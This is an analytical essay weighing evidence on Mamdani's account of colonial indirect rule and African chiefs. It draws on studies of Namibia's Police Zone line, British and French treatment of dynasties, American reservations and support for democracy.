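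In *The Paradox of Traditional Chiefs in Democratic Africa* (2015), Kate Baldwin argues that chiefs can be accountable without elections. They live among the people they govern and usually expect to stay in office for life, so they benefit from lasting improvements. They also help elected politicians organize local projects. In *Indirect Colonial Rule Undermines Support for Democracy* (2018), Lechler and McNamee interviewed a senior leader in northern Namibia, who said of officials planning a road or a clinic, "they have to come to me first". A leader with this power can block a clinic as well as help get it built. Electing chiefs is not an obvious improvement. Baldwin and Eric Mvukiyehe found that introducing elections for chiefs in Liberia may have made people less willing to work together.

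Defenders of Mamdani can reply that people may trust chiefs because they depend on them, as may be the case in Sierra Leone. People can also accept the office of chief while hating the man who holds it. The sociologist Matthew Lange notes that when Sierra Leoneans rebelled against chiefs' abuses in the mid-1950s, they asked for new chiefs rather than a new system.

Chiefs in most countries have also lost the power to conscript labor, so their popularity today is weak evidence about chiefs in 1930. But this reply also weakens Mamdani's thesis, because if chiefs lost the powers that made them despots, then independence or the reforms just before it changed the countryside more than he allows.

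### From African chiefs to American reservations

Mamdani's *Neither Settler nor Native* (2020) moves from the powers of chiefs to the way states divide people into permanent groups, such as settlers and natives or majorities and minorities. It treats the American Indian reservation as an early model for this kind of rule. Settlers made themselves the nation and gave the people they conquered separate territories and institutions. In Mamdani's view, South Africa's homelands followed the same pattern.

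The history of the reservations supports the claim about separate political status much better than the claim about an all-powerful chief. All American Indians have been U.S. citizens since 1924, and many have elected their councils since the 1930s. Influence also ran from Africa to the United States, through John Collier's borrowing from British Africa.

*The Making of the Essential Mamdani* approves of the wider scope of the later work but warns that the concepts lose touch with African history as they are applied more widely. The warning applies here because, if a chief, an agent's police force and an elected council can all count as the same kind of rule, the concept no longer tells us what subjects could do about a bad ruler. Mamdani's more recent *Slow Poison* is a political history of Uganda under Idi Amin and Yoweri Museveni, and returns to the country where many of his questions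 began.

### British and French treatment of old dynasties

Mamdani's claim that France followed Britain into indirect rule implies that the two empires ended up with much the same system. Crowder had argued in 1964 that the French and British systems differed in kind. In *Continuity or change?*, the political scientist Carl Müller-Crepon tests whether they differed, using an encyclopedia of African states and their rulers. He follows about 120 polities from colonization onward and records whether each ruling line lasted until independence.

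France ended about twice the share of ruling lines that Britain did. After adjusting for population, geography and the age of the state, Müller-Crepon estimates that British rule raised a line's chance of survival by 25 to 32 percentage points. Almost half of individual rulers lost their positions or their lives in the first year of French colonization, compared with 35 percent under Britain and about 10 percent in an ordinary year before colonization.

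The British might simply have colonized kingdoms that were easier to preserve, so Müller-Crepon also compares polities on either side of borders that run inland from the West African coast, where the French and British sides were more alike. The difference is at least as large there, but the estimates are imprecise because there are few kingdoms. Nigeria supplies 42 percent of the polities, and when he drops it from the version with the most adjustments, the estimated effect shrinks by about 40 percent and could be due to chance.

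The results are good evidence against treating the empires as interchangeable but weak evidence about despotism, because an emir from an old family could be more tyrannical than a clerk whom the French had made chief. The study also covers only places that had ruling dynasties, while most of the local areas in British Africa that Bolt and colleagues coded had no precolonial state.

The difference between the empires may have lasted. *Traditional institutions in Africa past and present*, a follow-up by Clara Neupert-Wentz and Müller-Crepon, measures how formally organized traditional authorities are today. In former British colonies, they are more formally organized where precolonial states were centralized, but former French colonies show no such pattern.

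### Support for democracy in Namibia

In 1897 a cattle plague called rinderpest killed about 95 percent of the herds in central and southern Namibia, then a German colony. Officials set up a veterinary cordon roughly along the northern limit of German control to protect the settlers' remaining cattle. The line later became the boundary of the Police Zone. Germany and then South Africa ruled directly south of the line, where they gave most of the land to white settlers, and governed through African headmen and chiefs north of it.

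The line cut across the territories of several peoples. If the plague had come a few years earlier or later, the line would have run somewhere else. Lechler and McNamee therefore treat the kind of rule that people near it experienced as close to accidental. They used Afrobarometer surveys from 1999 to 2008 to compare about 1,400 people living within 100 kilometers of one northern stretch:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × north + ethnic group + region + survey round + controls + error

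The variable "north" is 1 for people on the formerly indirectly ruled side and 0 for the rest, so β₁ is the estimated effect of indirect rule. The terms for ethnic group and region restrict the comparison to members of the same group in the same region. The fuller version also adjusts for age, sex, education, poverty and distance to the capital. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level; the others are significant only at the 10 percent level.

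| Outcome | Average | Effect, basic version | Effect, fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for democracy, from 1 to 3 | 2.4 | −0.26* | −0.20 |
| Reports voting in the last national election | 72% | −21 points* | −16 points |
| Contact with traditional leaders, from 0 to 3 | 0.7 | +0.39* | +0.42 |

People in the north also agreed more that citizens should respect authority. The result for democracy holds within a band of 50 kilometers and across the whole country, and it disappears, as it should, when the line is moved artificially north or south.

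The evidence is still fairly thin. In the fuller version, the 95 percent range for support for democracy runs from −0.44 to +0.03, which includes no effect. Only 254 respondents lived on the southern side. The result for voting does not hold when the width of the band changes.

The meaning of "direct rule" is a larger problem. In southern Namibia it meant losing the land and working on white farms under police control. German troops also killed most of the Herero people and about half of the Nama between 1904 and 1908, mainly south of the line. Families who went through this may value the vote more for reasons unrelated to chiefs. Comparing people within the same ethnic group does not solve this, because relatives on opposite sides of the line had different experiences.

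The study also does not show that northern chiefs were despots. Northerners were no more afraid of unjust arrest than southerners and trusted the police slightly more. Lechler and McNamee think that chiefs there keep their position through social ties rather than force, and that living under respected but unelected leaders makes elections seem less necessary. Mamdani could therefore be right that chiefs hinder democracy, even where he is wrong to describe them as despots.

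The Namibian finding does not necessarily contradict Logan's, because she compares people who support chiefs with people who do not, while the Namibian study compares places where chiefs have more or less power. A powerful chief could weaken support for elections among everyone in an area, including people who dislike the chief.

### Which links hold

The evidence for Mamdani's thesis is strongest on custom and tribe. Natal turned an official version of custom into law, and Namibia is an even plainer example of a government making tribes. South African officials looked for a paramount chief in northern Kaoko in the 1920s and found none. In 1927 the administration gave itself the legal power to create tribes, and it appointed headmen over them. McNamee (2019), in *Indirect colonial rule and the salience of ethnicity*, finds that Africans identify more strongly with their ethnic group in countries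 where colonial rule was more indirect. Near the line between direct and indirect rule in Namibia, ethnic parties also do better on the northern, indirectly ruled side. The state had great influence over which group a person belonged to and what membership entailed, although, as Berry shows, it did not control custom completely.

The claim that chiefs held all local power is true of some places but not of British Africa as a whole around 1950. The narrower claim that British rule made chiefs less accountable to their people is better supported. *African Chiefs*, a study of West Africa, argues that precolonial chiefs had to compete for followers and that British rule weakened this pressure. Even a chief with a council could therefore be less accountable than precolonial chiefs had been.

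Some revolts fit Mamdani's account of resistance and others do not. In western Uganda, the Rwenzururu movement rose in the 1960s against the Toro kingdom's rule over the Konzo and Amba peoples, then set up a king of its own. As Freund observes, such movements often reproduced the kind of authority they were fighting. The Women's War of 1929, however, spread from the Igbo to the Ibibio because palm oil prices and a feared tax on women affected both peoples. This supports the critics who want more attention paid to class and economics.

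The claim about independence is the least settled. Sierra Leone kept its ruling families, while Guinea and Tanzania abolished their chiefs. In Rwanda, elected mayors soon behaved much like the chiefs they replaced. Freund takes the Rwandan revolution as a warning that ending local despotism is not enough to produce democracy.
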